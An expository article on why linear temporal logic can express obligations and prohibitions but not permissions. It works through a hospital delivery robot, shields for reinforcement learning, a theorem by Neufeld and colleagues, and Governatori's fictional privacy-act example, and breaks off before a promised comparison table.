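# Representing permissions in temporal-logic specifications for artificial agents

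## Temporal-logic specifications, norms and the two kinds of permission

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing what happens over a sequence of moments. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and engineers have since used it to specify acceptable behaviour for robots, planning systems and agents that learn by trial and error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agents built on large language models (LLMs), calls temporal logic the dominant specification language in that field.

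Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. For a machine to follow norms such as traffic law or a hospital's house rules, they must be written in a language its software can process. Prohibitions are fairly easy to express in LTL, because a formula can describe the behaviour that a prohibition rules out. However, no LTL formula means that something is permitted. "Permitted" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that no rule forbids an act or that some rule grants it.

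### Traces and formulas

A specification in LTL starts from a list of atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false at a given moment. For a delivery robot in a hospital, three will do: w for "the robot is in the ward", e for "a member of staff is escorting the robot", and l for "the robot is in the staff lift". Each state of the world carries a label, the set of propositions true in it. A trace is one complete sequence of states that the robot may produce, such as this one:

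| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | corridor | staff lift | ward, with a nurse | charging station |
| True propositions | none | l | w, e | none |

Standard LTL works on infinite traces, so suppose that the robot stays at the charging station for ever and the last column repeats. (A variant called LTLf works on traces that end.)

An atomic proposition on its own describes only the first moment of a trace. The robot starts in the corridor, so w is false of this trace. Temporal operators let a formula describe later moments.

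- X means "next". X l is true, because the robot is in the lift at moment 1.
- F means "eventually". F w is true, because the robot is in the ward at moment 2.
- G means "always". G ¬w, "the robot is never in the ward", is false for the same reason. G(w → e), "whenever the robot is in the ward it has an escort", is true: at moment 2 both w and e hold, and at every other moment w is false, which makes the conditional true by default.
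- U means "until". ¬w U e is true, because the escort is there at moment 2 and the robot is outside the ward at every moment before that.

The last operator, U, is stronger than the English word "until". φ U ψ requires ψ to be true at some point, so ¬w U e is false of a trace on which no escort ever arrives, even if the robot never goes near the ward. Logicians usually take X and U as basic and define the other two: F φ is ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true, and G φ is ¬F ¬φ.

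A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at moment 0 of the trace. A system satisfies a formula when every trace it can produce does. Any trace satisfies either φ or ¬φ, but a system may satisfy neither. For example, a robot that takes the lift on some runs and a ramp on others satisfies neither F l nor ¬F l. An LTL formula describes one line of events at a time, while branching-time logics quantify over several possible futures.

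### What planners, learners and shields do with a formula

A planner uses a model of what each action does to search for a sequence of actions whose trace satisfies the formula. *Soteria* (2026) applies the same pattern to software rather than robots, describing verified planning for LLM agents. A trace records the agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. A run conforms when its trace satisfies every specification and every call meets its tool's precondition. The specifications are first-order formulas, not LTL, but checking them also gives a yes-or-no answer about a single trace.

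A reinforcement learning agent starts without a plan and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The usual model is a labelled Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward function, and a labelling function that lists the atomic propositions true in each state. Rewards are a clumsy way to express "never enter this area", which is one reason for using LTL.

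Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni describe the standard method in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Software first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels one after another and tracks what is needed to decide whether the formula is satisfied. For ¬w U e, the automaton needs three states. It starts in "waiting". From there, a label containing e moves it to "satisfied", a label containing w without e moves it to "failed", and any other label leaves it in "waiting". The learner then works in a combined process, where each state pairs a state of the world with a state of the automaton. It looks for the policy most likely to meet the automaton's acceptance condition, which here means reaching "satisfied". The learner can only maximise this probability, because the environment may prevent even the best policy from succeeding.

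A shield sits between an agent and the world and filters out unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced an algorithm that builds shields automatically from temporal-logic specifications, without any knowledge of the learner's internal workings. Suppose the robot is at the ward door with no escort, and its specification forbids it to enter alone. A pre-shield offers it every action except entering. A post-shield lets it choose an action, and substitutes another if it chooses to enter. Shields are supposed to interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines this strictly, so that a shield steps in if and only if the run would otherwise be sure to violate the specification.

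The drawback is that the shield's builder needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. Recent designs also account for chance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield lists the randomised choices allowed for each observation and each state of a monitor. The monitor can also track a "violation budget", the probability of violating the specification that the agent may still use up. An action is allowed here only in the weak sense that its risk of a violation is low enough, whether or not anyone has granted permission for it.

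### Norms and compliance specifications

A norm is a rule that obliges, prohibits or permits something, usually under a condition. The set of norms that applies to an agent is its code. Deontic logicians write O(p|q) for "when q is true, p is obligatory". In *Norm and Action* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of modern deontic logic, called a norm hypothetical if it has an added condition. His example, in the chapter *The Analysis of Norms*, is an order to shut a certain window if it starts raining. A plain order to shut the window is categorical because its only condition is that the window is open. A norm without an added condition is written O(p|⊤), or simply O(p). Once q is true, O(p|q) generally yields the plain obligation O(p), a step that logicians call factual detachment.

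Prohibition needs no symbol of its own. Von Wright pointed out that what one ought to do is what one must not leave undone, and the other way round, so a prohibition of p under condition q is the obligation O(¬p|q). (Some papers write F(p|q) for this. That F stands for "forbidden" and has nothing to do with the temporal operator.)

The obligation operator does not refer to time, so someone has to decide what it requires over a whole trace. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguishes maintenance obligations, which hold at every moment when their condition does, from achievement obligations, which require that something happen eventually. The duty to wear a helmet while cycling is a maintenance obligation, while the duty to go shopping when your spouse asks is an achievement obligation. A state violates a maintenance obligation O(p|q) if q is true and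 p is false in that state, and a trace complies with the obligation if it contains no such state.

It is now easy to bring in LTL. A compliance specification is an LTL formula true of exactly those traces that violate no norm of the code. For a code with the single norm O(p|q), that formula is

G(q → p)

or "always, if q then p". Its negation is equivalent to F(q ∧ ¬p), "at some moment q holds and p does not". This is the violation specification of the norm, true of exactly the traces that break it. If the hospital's only norm is that the robot must keep out of the ward while it has no escort, O(¬w|¬e), the compliance specification is G(¬e → ¬w). The four-state trace above satisfies it.

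Neufeld and colleagues state explicitly that G(q → p) only picks out the traces that comply with "p is obligatory when q". It is not a translation of the obligation. Suppose the ward has a locked door that the robot can open only when a nurse is with it. Every trace the robot can produce then satisfies G(¬e → ¬w), whether or not the hospital has made a rule about the ward. Now suppose the door has no lock, the hospital has made the rule, and the robot breaks it. The formula is false of what the robot did, but the rule is still in force, which is why the robot has done something wrong.

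Unlike an obligation, which can hold even when the agent violates it, a formula G p cannot be true while p is false. Neufeld reports an objection from the literature based on this difference. If G p meant that p is obligatory, an agent that had violated the obligation would have both G p and ¬p as premises. These contradict each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the agent could conclude that it was now free to do as it liked.

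This matters when we ask what the code contains, though it may not matter much to someone building a shield, since the shield only has to keep the robot on complying traces.

### Weak and strong permission

For a long time, deontic logicians treated permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary, so you may do p if you are not obliged to refrain from p. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives the once-standard definition of permission as ¬O¬p. Neufeld and colleagues define weak permission with the conditional version, ¬O(¬p|q).

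Von Wright once held this view himself but came to think it a serious error. He argued that nobody can list every possible kind of act, because new kinds keep appearing. No one could get drunk, he remarked, before people had discovered how to distil alcohol. When a new kind of act appears, an authority may consider whether to permit it, but until then its code does not cover the act. So some of the acts an authority has not forbidden are subject to its norms, and others are not. Von Wright called an act permitted in the weak sense if it is not forbidden, and permitted in the strong sense if it is not forbidden but subject to norm. Every strong permission is therefore also a weak one, but not the reverse.

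Roughly, an act is strongly permitted if the authority has considered it and decided to allow it. A strong permission can also follow logically from other norms the authority has issued, so the authority may not be aware of having given it. Weak permissions, in his account, "are not prescriptions or norms at all".

Sixty years later the distinction has much the same shape. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, work in input/output logic, which treats a norm as a pair (condition, consequence) and computes what a set of norms yields in a given context. They keep two sets, one of norms that oblige and one of norms that permit. In a given context:

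- x is weakly permitted if ¬x is not among the outputs of the obliging norms;
- x is strongly permitted if x is an output of the obliging norms taken together with at most one permitting norm.

Only one permission can be used at a time, so permissions don't add up. Alice may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to drink and drive. On this account, weak permission is not a normative notion "per se", since it comes from the absence of norms. The more obligations the logic derives from the same code of norms, the fewer weak permissions there are.

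Definitions of strong permission differ on whether a strongly permitted act can also be forbidden. Von Wright's definition requires that the act not be forbidden. The input/output definition has no such clause, so a badly drafted code could both forbid a trip to Paris and strongly permit it. Work on artificial agents mostly takes a third approach, in which the permission overrides the prohibition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right there if it is safe. The permission is an exception to the prohibition. While the exception holds, no norm in force forbids the turn, so the turn is also weakly permitted, as von Wright's definition requires.

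"Not forbidden" also has two readings. A code might entail ¬O(¬p|q), which denies that a prohibition exists, or it might merely fail to entail the prohibition. If the code does not address the case, only the second reading holds. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives what it calls the most popular view in legal logic, which adopts the second reading: an act is strongly permitted if the code entails the permission, and weakly permitted if the code does not entail a prohibition. This reading suits a robot with a finite rule book.

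The same paper also shows that the meanings of "strong" and "weak" permission are not settled. In its example, a set of house rules allows both having and not having a cat but does not mention bobcats, so cats are strongly permitted and bobcats weakly permitted. The paper then defines the terms differently, using preference. Strong permission is indifference, meaning an equal preference for both options, and weak permission is the absence of any preference between them. These exclude each other, so no act could be permitted in both senses, whereas for von Wright every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted.

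Other writers connect strong permission with free choice, the principle that permission to take the lift or the ramp is permission to take whichever you like. Unrestricted free choice causes trouble in a logic where permission to take the lift implies permission to take the lift or open the drugs cabinet, because it then gives permission to open the drugs cabinet. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) therefore looks for a restricted version that respects the idea that strong permissions come from explicit norms. Because "strong permission" has several meanings, it helps to check which one a paper uses. "Positive" and "explicit" are common synonyms for strong in von Wright's sense, and "negative" and "tacit" for weak.

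### Two codes for a hospital robot

The delivery robot can carry both kinds of permission at once. Write Ps(p|q) for a norm that grants p when q is true. Code A has two norms:

- O(¬w|⊤): the robot must not be in the ward.
- Ps(w|e): the robot may be in the ward when escorted.

Code A has two norms, neither of which concerns the staff lift. Code B has the same two norms and a third, Ps(l|⊤), which permits the robot to use the lift.

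| Situation | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| In the ward without an escort | prohibited | prohibited |
| In the ward with an escort | strongly permitted | strongly permitted |
| In the staff lift | weakly permitted only | strongly permitted |

The strength of the permission in the third norm depends on what other norms the hospital issues. Von Wright distinguished degrees of strong permission. The lowest is toleration, which means that the authority will not itself interfere. If the hospital also forbids staff to block the robot's way into the lift, the permission becomes what he called a right, and if the hospital orders staff to hold the doors, it becomes a claim. Both additions are ordinary norms addressed to other people, for which one could write compliance specifications. Von Wright concluded that toleration is the only part of a permission that might not reduce to commands and prohibitions.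 He suggested that even toleration may reduce to them, if it amounts to a promise by the authority not to interfere. Either way, the duty not to interfere would fall on the hospital, not the robot.

Code B only tolerates use of the lift, so its third norm requires nothing of the robot. The robot breaks no rule by never using the lift or by riding in it all day. Under both codes, the only violation is being in the ward without an escort, so both have the same compliance specification, G(¬e → ¬w).

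## Why no formula of linear temporal logic states a permission

Codes A and B treat the lift differently but have the same compliance specification, G(¬e → ¬w), so the specification leaves out something the hospital has decided. The obvious repair is to add a formula for each permission. For example, Code A permits the robot to be in the ward when escorted, which sounds easy to write in LTL.

### Candidate translations

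One candidate is F w, "the robot is eventually in the ward". If the robot only ever carries trays to the kitchen, it never uses its permission and breaks no rule, but F w is false of its trace. If the hospital added F w to the specification, a planner would have to send the robot into the ward, so the permission would become an order. F w is also true of a robot that enters the ward alone, which the permission doesn't cover. F(w ∧ e) fixes this second problem, but it still requires the robot to enter the ward.

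Guido Governatori used the LTL operator F ("eventually") for permission when he formalised a privacy law in 2015. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that "A is permitted" and "A will eventually happen" have completely different meanings. They did not consider this an objection to using LTL for norms, because a formula can still separate compliant traces from violating ones.

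Making the escort a condition does not help either. G(e → w) requires the robot to be in the ward at every moment when it has an escort, so the robot would violate the formula if a nurse joined it in the corridor. G(e → F w) is weaker, but it still requires the robot to visit the ward eventually whenever it has an escort.

The formula w ∨ ¬w, "the robot is in the ward or it is not", also fails to state the permission, because it is a tautology. Both it and G(e → (w ∨ ¬w)) are true of every trace, so adding either to a specification does not change which traces the specification allows. A hospital that banned the robot from the ward could add either formula to its specification without contradiction.

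Deontic logic expresses permission as ¬O¬p (p is not forbidden), which according to *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) is still the general treatment of weak permission. If G ¬w expresses the prohibition on being in the ward, then the permission to be there must be ¬G ¬w, which by the definition of G is again F w. Neufeld and colleagues give this mismatch between permission and eventual occurrence as one reason why G p is a poor translation of "p is obligatory".

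The conditional version fails more strikingly. To say that the robot may be in the ward alone is to deny the obligation O(¬w|¬e). If we translate this permission by negating the obligation's compliance specification, we get the violation specification, F(¬e ∧ w), which is true of exactly those traces on which the robot is in the ward alone at some moment.

All these attempts fail because a trace in linear temporal logic has only one future. In that future, w is either true at some moment or never true, so the trace does not represent a visit that the robot could have made but did not.

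If an engineer tries to get round this by adding an atomic proposition, say r for "the rules now permit the robot to be in the ward", all the reasoning about permission happens outside LTL. G(w → r) is a well-formed LTL formula, but LTL treats r like any other proposition. No law of the logic connects r with the absence of a prohibition, so somebody has to read the rules and work out where r is true before labelling the states with it.

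### The theorem of Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni

The failure of a few candidate formulas doesn't prove that no formula works. Neufeld notes that others had conjectured that LTL could not have an obligation operator, but without a definitive argument. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni supplied one with a theorem published in 2022.

They distinguish implicit from explicit representations of a norm. A compliance specification is an implicit representation. An explicit representation would use an LTL operator, Ob, that behaves like "it is obligatory that". The LTL formula Ob(p, q), built from p and q, would represent "p is obligatory when q is true". For Ob to be useful, a trace should satisfy Ob(p, q) if and only if it complies with O(p|q).

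The proof assumes that such an operator exists and that some trace complies with some obligation. This version uses the hospital's rule that the robot must keep out of the ward while it has no escort.

1. On the four-state trace in the previous section, the robot is in the ward only while a nurse is with it, so the trace complies with O(¬w|¬e).
2. The trace therefore satisfies Ob(¬w, ¬e).
3. Since Ob(¬w, ¬e) directly represents the obligation, its negation represents the claim that there is no such obligation. That claim is a weak permission to be in the ward alone.
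4. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with this one, including the four-state trace.
5. The trace therefore satisfies ¬Ob(¬w, ¬e).
6. The trace now satisfies a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

The fourth step is the surprising one. Neufeld gives the example of a person who is permitted to enter a room and stays outside. The person hasn't used the permission but has done nothing wrong. Compliance therefore differs from truth, since a trace satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ. It can comply with both an obligation and the denial of that obligation when each is considered separately, although no consistent code could have both in force at once.

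The theorem assumes that some trace complies with some obligation. This assumption is very mild, since there is little point in giving an agent rules that it cannot follow. In the dissertation, Neufeld restates the theorem for arbitrary infinite sequences of labels instead of the paths available in one environment, which makes the assumption even milder.

The assumption about negation is stronger. In Neufeld and colleagues' statement, the conjecture that the theorem refutes links compliance with satisfaction only for obligations. Step 5 extends the link to denied obligations, on the grounds that if an operator really represented obligation, its negation would represent the lack of an obligation. The contradiction does not arise without this requirement, which Neufeld and colleagues drop. G(q → p) then still picks out the traces that comply with O(p|q), but its negation need not be read as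 a permission.

One could also object to step 4. Von Wright held that weak permissions are not norms at all, and if he was right, it is odd to ask whether a trace complies with one. This objection blocks the proof, but it doesn't provide a formula that states a weak permission. If it makes no sense to say that a trace complies with or violates a weak permission, it is hard to see which traces should satisfy such a formula.

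The theorem does not rule out a translation that ignores negation. Such a translation writes G(q → p) for each obligation and ⊤ for each permission. It passes the test of compliance, because every trace complies with every permission and every trace satisfies ⊤. It is also the only translation that passes, since any formula true of every trace is logically equivalent to ⊤.

Translating permissions as ⊤ makes them all identical, so the hospital could replace permission to use the lift with permission to open the drugs cabinet without changing the specification. Code B therefore has the same compliance specification as Code A, because its extra norm about the lift adds only "and ⊤". The permission to be in the ward with an escort does affect the specification of both codes, but only by narrowing the prohibition, not by adding a formula of its own.

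### Permissions that someone else can violate

The person who holds a permission cannot violate it. In a contract, though, one party's permission may need the other party's cooperation. A customer who is permitted to buy, for example, needs a shop that is willing to sell. Pace and Schapachnik (2011), in *Permissions in contracts, a logical insight*, complained that most formal studies of contracts leave this out because they cover only one party, or each party separately.

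*Contract Automata* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2016) describes a formalism that can represent permissions. A contract automaton is a state machine in which each state carries the clauses then in force. In one example, a music service makes a one-time offer. Once the user accepts, the contract enters a state that permits her to listen. The first listen moves it to a second such state, the second listen to a third, and the third listen to a state with no clauses.

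The parties are state machines too, and they must act together on shared actions. If an action needs nobody else, the permission to perform it cannot be violated. If the action is shared, the other party violates the permission by providing no viable way to perform it. A set of actions A is viable for a party when

O ⊆ A and F ∩ A = ∅

where O is the set of actions that the party is obliged to perform and F the set that it is forbidden to perform (this F has nothing to do with "eventually"). So the other party has to offer at least one move that contains the permitted action and lets the holder of the permission meet all her other duties.

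Suppose a bank's customer is permitted to withdraw money and permitted not to make a deposit, but must pay a fee and must not steal. The bank respects both permissions if it offers a move that includes withdrawing and paying the fee but not depositing or stealing, whether or not the customer ever withdraws anything.

Code B permits the hospital robot to use the staff lift. If the lift opens only when a separate controller allows it, a controller that never did so would violate the permission on this account. This is an exception to step 4 of the proof, but it doesn't necessarily give LTL anything to describe, because the violation need not appear in the trace. When the robot rolls past the lift and takes the ramp, its trace is the same whether or not the lift would have opened if the robot had stopped.

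In *Conditional Permissions in Contracts*, Pace, Schapachnik and Schneider (2015) therefore do not mark violations of unconditional permissions in traces. They discuss a university statute that permits students over 21 to vote for School President. A school can satisfy this permission even if a student never votes, as long as the school made voting available to her. The trace matters only for determining whether she is old enough for the permission to apply. Whether the school respects the permission depends on the structure of the system, including branches that nobody took.

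### What happens when traces are removed

Another argument does not depend on the idea of violating a permission. A system satisfies an LTL formula exactly when all its traces do, so a system that satisfies the formula will still satisfy it after some of its traces are removed. An LTL formula can therefore forbid certain traces, but it can never require a system to keep one.

The first of three robots visits the ward with a nurse on some runs and stays out on others. The second has only the runs on which the first stays out, and the third has only the runs on which the first visits. We want a formula satisfied by systems that leave entry open, meaning they have at least one trace with a visit and at least one without.

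| Formula | Sometimes visits | Never visits | Always visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F w | no | no | yes |
| G ¬w | no | yes | no |
| w ∨ ¬w | yes | yes | yes |
| G(w → e) | yes | yes | yes |
| Formula wanted | yes | no | no |

No LTL formula gives the pattern in the last row. The traces of the second and third robots are subsets of the first robot's traces, so all three robots satisfy any formula that the first satisfies. For the same reason, no LTL formula can even express "a visit is possible", which the first and third robots should satisfy and the second should not.

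Computer scientists knew about this limitation long before anyone tried to teach norms to learning agents. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, considers properties of the form "always possibly P", meaning that at every point in every run, the system can still continue in some way that eventually makes P true. No formula of linear-time temporal logic has that meaning for all systems. For any one system, though, it is possible to write a formula that does the job. Let Π be the formula that specifies the system. The new formula is true of a trace σ when the following holds:

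if σ satisfies Π, then for every finite beginning ρ of σ there is a continuation τ such that ρ followed by τ satisfies Π, and P is true somewhere in τ.

"Always possibly P" holds for the system if and only if this formula is true of every trace whatsoever. The definition has to mention Π, because the continuations that matter are the ones this particular system allows. If the hospital changes the robot's software, it needs a new formula. (Lamport works in TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, which can express the definition with the help of an operator that hides variables.)

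Lamport's example has two counters, x and y, both starting at 0. At each step the system changes x by one in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by one instead. He wants to prove that it is always possible for y to reach 17, even though in many runs it never does, because x can move away from 0 and not return. He writes a stricter set of moves that bring x back to 0 and then move y towards 17. He then proves that y must reach 17 if the system keeps making these moves, which is an ordinary linear-time statement. Since the system can switch to them after any finite run, it is always possible for y to reach 17.

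One could do the same for the hospital robot with the plan "return to the nurses' station, wait for an escort, go to the ward". If the robot can start that plan at any point in any run, and the plan always succeeds, then an escorted visit is always possible.

Lamport wanted to use such proofs to check models. The note that accompanies *Proving Possibility Properties* gives the example of a cash machine. Its designer does not have to specify that a user can press a button, since the user is not part of the machine. But if pressing the button were impossible in the designer's mathematical model, the model would be wrong. The hospital's model could be wrong in the same way. A model in which the ward door never opens satisfies G(¬e → ¬w), and nobody would learn from the formula that the robot could never make a delivery there.

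The argument from removing traces depends on the requirement that all traces satisfy the formula. Reinforcement learning usually works with probabilities instead, and if a system only has to satisfy a formula with probability one, it can stop satisfying the formula when traces are removed. Suppose a nurse keeps offering to escort the robot, and the robot tosses a fair coin each time to decide whether to go in. The robot eventually enters with probability one, so it satisfies F w in this sense. But in one possible trace the coin lands tails every time, and a robot with only that trace does not satisfy F w.

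The conclusion still holds, but it needs a different argument. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin once, in the corridor, and from then on behaves either like the robot that never visits or like the one that always does. This robot leaves entry open. If a formula has probability a for the robot that never visits and b for the robot that always visits, its probability for the coin-tosser is (a + b)/2, which equals one only if a and b are both one. So if the coin-tosser satisfies a formula with probability one, the other two robots do too, although neither leaves entry open.

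### Possible and permitted

A formula stating that a visit is possible would not mean that the visit is permitted. Branching-time logics have such formulas, because they can express that at least one future contains a visit. If the ward door is unlocked and the robot is alone, it is able to go in but does not have permission. If a nurse is beside it but the door has jammed, the visit is permitted but impossible. The remedies also differ, because the jammed door needs repair and no change to the code would help.

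Weak permission requires a narrower kind of possibility, that of doing something without breaking a rule. LTL tools can check for this by testing a property of formulas, but no LTL formula states the permission itself.

A code with compliance specification C leaves room for an act a exactly when C ∧ F a is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes it true. For the hospital robot, C is G(¬e → ¬w), or equivalently G(w → e).

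- G(w → e) ∧ F(w ∧ e) is satisfiable. The four-state trace makes it true, so an escorted visit is weakly permitted.
- G(w → e) ∧ F(w ∧ ¬e) is unsatisfiable, because any visit without an escort makes the first half false. Being in the ward alone is prohibited.
- G(w → e) ∧ F l is satisfiable, so using the lift is weakly permitted.

C ∧ F a is satisfiable exactly when C does not entail G ¬a. The satisfiability query therefore tests for weak permission, under which an act is permitted if the code does not entail a prohibition of it. The query succeeds if at least one trace satisfies C ∧ F a, while under the all-traces reading a formula holds only if every trace satisfies it. This is why theQuery can detect an open possibility that no formula can express.

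As it stands, the query considers every sequence of labels, including sequences that no robot could produce. To ask about a given hospital, one can give a model checker, a program that tests whether all traces of a model satisfy a formula, a model of the building and the formula

G(w → e) → G ¬(w ∧ e)

A model checker can test the formula "if the robot complies, it never makes an escorted visit". If the formula fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a compliant trace with an escorted visit. If the formula holds, no such trace is possible in the building.

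The two queries can disagree. On a ward where nurses never escort robots at night, a model of the night shift yields no compliant visit, although the code has not changed and the general query still succeeds. A more awkward case is a hospital where nurses wait only inside the ward. The code does not prohibit the robot from being in the ward with a nurse, and the general query succeeds. An escorted visit is physically possible, but the robot must first enter alone, which violates the code. Running both queries at least shows that the obstacle lies in the combination of the rule and the building.

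### Asking the query carefully

A positive answer means only that the act occurs on at least one compliant trace, so the act may still be prohibited at some times when the agent might want to do it. Suppose the hospital allows the robot a single visit to the ward, lasting one moment. We can write this rule as G(w → X G ¬w), which means that once the robot has been in the ward, it is never there again. The query with F w succeeds. To learn that a second visit is prohibited, we have to query F(w ∧ X F w), which fails.

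This matters when a contract promises a permission under a broad condition. In an example from Azzopardi and colleagues, a contract between John and his bank permits him to make transfers whenever he is logged in to his account, but prohibits them after a malicious login attempt until the bank has resolved it. Write i for "John is logged in", t for "John makes a transfer" and m for "a malicious attempt is still unresolved". The prohibition gives G(m → ¬t). Adding F(i ∧ t) produces a satisfiable formula, so John seems to have the permission he was promised. But a malicious attempt may occur while he is logged in, and adding F(i ∧ m ∧ t) instead makes the formula unsatisfiable. A drafter testing "whenever he is logged in" has to combine it with the conditions in the other clauses.

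Past violations cause another difficulty. Suppose the robot went into the ward alone on Monday, and on Tuesday we ask whether it may use the lift. If the query includes Monday's events, no trace can satisfy G(w → e), so the robot appears to be prohibited from doing anything, including using the lift or standing still. A sensible fix is to start the query from Tuesday morning, so that G ranges only over what the robot can still affect. This works for this rule, but it would lose information if the code contained duties that arise from Monday's offence, such as a duty to report it.

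The query also cannot detect strong permission, because it takes only the compliance specification as input and so returns the same answer for F l under Codes A and B. To find out whether the hospital has granted use of the lift, someone has to look at the hospital's list of norms.

The query is still useful to people who write rules. Existing software applies LTL model checking to regulations and contracts to find incoherent norms, and a permission that the other norms rule out is a natural thing to look for. Suppose a drafter takes the first norm of Code A literally and writes G ¬w, "the robot is never in the ward". The code also permits entry with an escort, so she tests G ¬w ∧ F(w ∧ e) and finds it unsatisfiable. Her specification rules out all escorted entry, so she must either drop the permission or weaken the prohibition to G(¬e → ¬w).

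She can do this because the permission's condition, e, is an ordinary fact about the robot's surroundings. A rule such as "if the robot may enter the ward, it may also enter the pharmacy" would be harder, because its condition is itself a permission and no LTL formula states a permission.

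## When one permission depends on another: the privacy-act example

Statutes sometimes make one permission depend on another. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Governatori built a small privacy act around such a rule and used it to question whether LTL is suitable for norms at all. He presented the paper at a conference on artificial intelligence and law in 2015, and Alechina and colleagues published their reply in 2016.

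The act is fictional, though he based it on the Australian Privacy Principles, which contain sections with the same logical structure. It has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

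The act defines personal information and medical information so that they do not overlap. Both sides of the dispute use the same four letters: A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for a court order, and D for collecting medical information.

Now suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time. It realises it had no right to the personal information and destroys it unread. Has the company complied with the act?

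Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but does not permit it, because if the company had been permitted to collect the information, it would have had nothing to make up for. The condition in section 3 therefore fails, so the collection of medical information is illegal, and the act provides no remedy for it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed. He calls this a "pseudo empirical" check, since only a court or a similar body could settle the matter. The sample is small, but his opponents also accept the verdict.

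He reduces the act to four norms:

- A is forbidden, and if A happens while it is forbidden, B is obligatory.
- If C, then A is permitted.
- D is forbidden.
- If A is permitted, then D is permitted.

The last norm has a permission as its condition, like the rule about the ward and the pharmacy.

### How the four formulas came about

Governatori writes a standing prohibition of A as G ¬A. For permission he uses F, because the negation of G ¬A is F A. He anticipates that readers will object to F, and he agrees with the objection. But he answers that the usual definition of permission leads to F, and that without F one would have to conclude that LTL does not support permissions.

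A word-for-word translation fails because it contains both G ¬A and C → F A, which contradict each other when there is a court order (C). In law the permission overrides the prohibition, so he restricts the prohibition to cases where the permission's condition is false, replacing G ¬A with ¬C → G ¬A.

He then makes the same repair to the rule about medical information. The condition of that permission is "A is permitted", which he has written as F A. The negation of F A is G ¬A, so the prohibition of D becomes G ¬A → G ¬D. This causes a problem because the condition is now a formula about what the company will do, whereas the first repair used a fact about the world, the absence of a court order.

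The compensation also needs work, because "if A is forbidden and happens anyway" translates to G ¬A ∧ A, which is never true. He therefore adds an operator, ⊗, for prohibitions with a remedy. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true of a trace if φ holds at every moment, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. Alechina and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to G φ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ F ψ), so ⊗ only abbreviates an ordinary LTL formula.

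The result is the following set of formulas:

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

### Checking the formulas on the company's trace

The company's trace looks like this:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | collects both kinds of information | destroys the personal information | nothing relevant |
| True propositions | A, D | B | none |

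C is false throughout. At moment 1 the four formulas come out as follows.

- N1 is true. There is no court order, but A happens at moment 1 and B follows at moment 2.
- N2 is true, because its condition, C, is false.
- N3 is true, because its condition, G ¬A, is false. The company has collected personal information.
- N4 is true, because A and D both happen.

The formulas are also true at every later moment, so the company passes Governatori's test for compliance with the act, although the lawyers said that it does not comply.

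The problem comes from N3, which he meant to forbid collecting medical information whenever collecting personal information is forbidden. In LTL, it means that if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information. Once the company has broken section 1 by collecting personal information, the condition of N3 is false and the formula no longer restricts the collection of medical information.

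N4 causes a further error, which the paper does not discuss. If the medical information is removed from the same trace, the company collects only personal information without an order and destroys it unread. Under the act this company is better off, since it has made up for its only offence. But F A is true and F D is false, so N4 is false, even though the company would have satisfied the formulas if it had also collected the medical information.

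Governatori noticed that N3 and N4 together make F A and F D equivalent, and he described this as a side effect that was harmless for his purpose. It is harmless for producing a paradox, but for judging LTL it matters a good deal that the formulas also fail on cases where nothing paradoxical happens.

### The reply's three formulas

Alechina and colleagues sort traces into classes by their status under the act and write one formula for each class, instead of translating the norms one by one.

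Fully compliant traces:

G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))

At every moment there is either a court order or no collection of either kind. This is the act's compliance specification.

Weakly compliant traces:

F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)

The company collects personal information without an order at least once, and it destroys the information each time. It never collects medical information without an order.

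Violating traces:

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

At some moment without an order, the company either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys.

Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The negation of the formula for violating traces requires that no medical collection occur without an order and that destruction follow every illegal collection of personal information. A trace that meets both requirements is weakly compliant if it contains an illegal collection of personal information and fully compliant if it does not.

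On the company's trace, the first formula is false because of moment 1. The second formula is also false. Its first two parts are true, but its third is false because the company collected medical information without an order. The third formula is true because ¬C and D both hold at moment 1. So the company has violated the act, as the lawyers said, and nothing it does after moment 1 can change that.

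A few other simple cases show how much the two formalisations differ. "Satisfied" in the fourth column means that N1 to N4 are all true.

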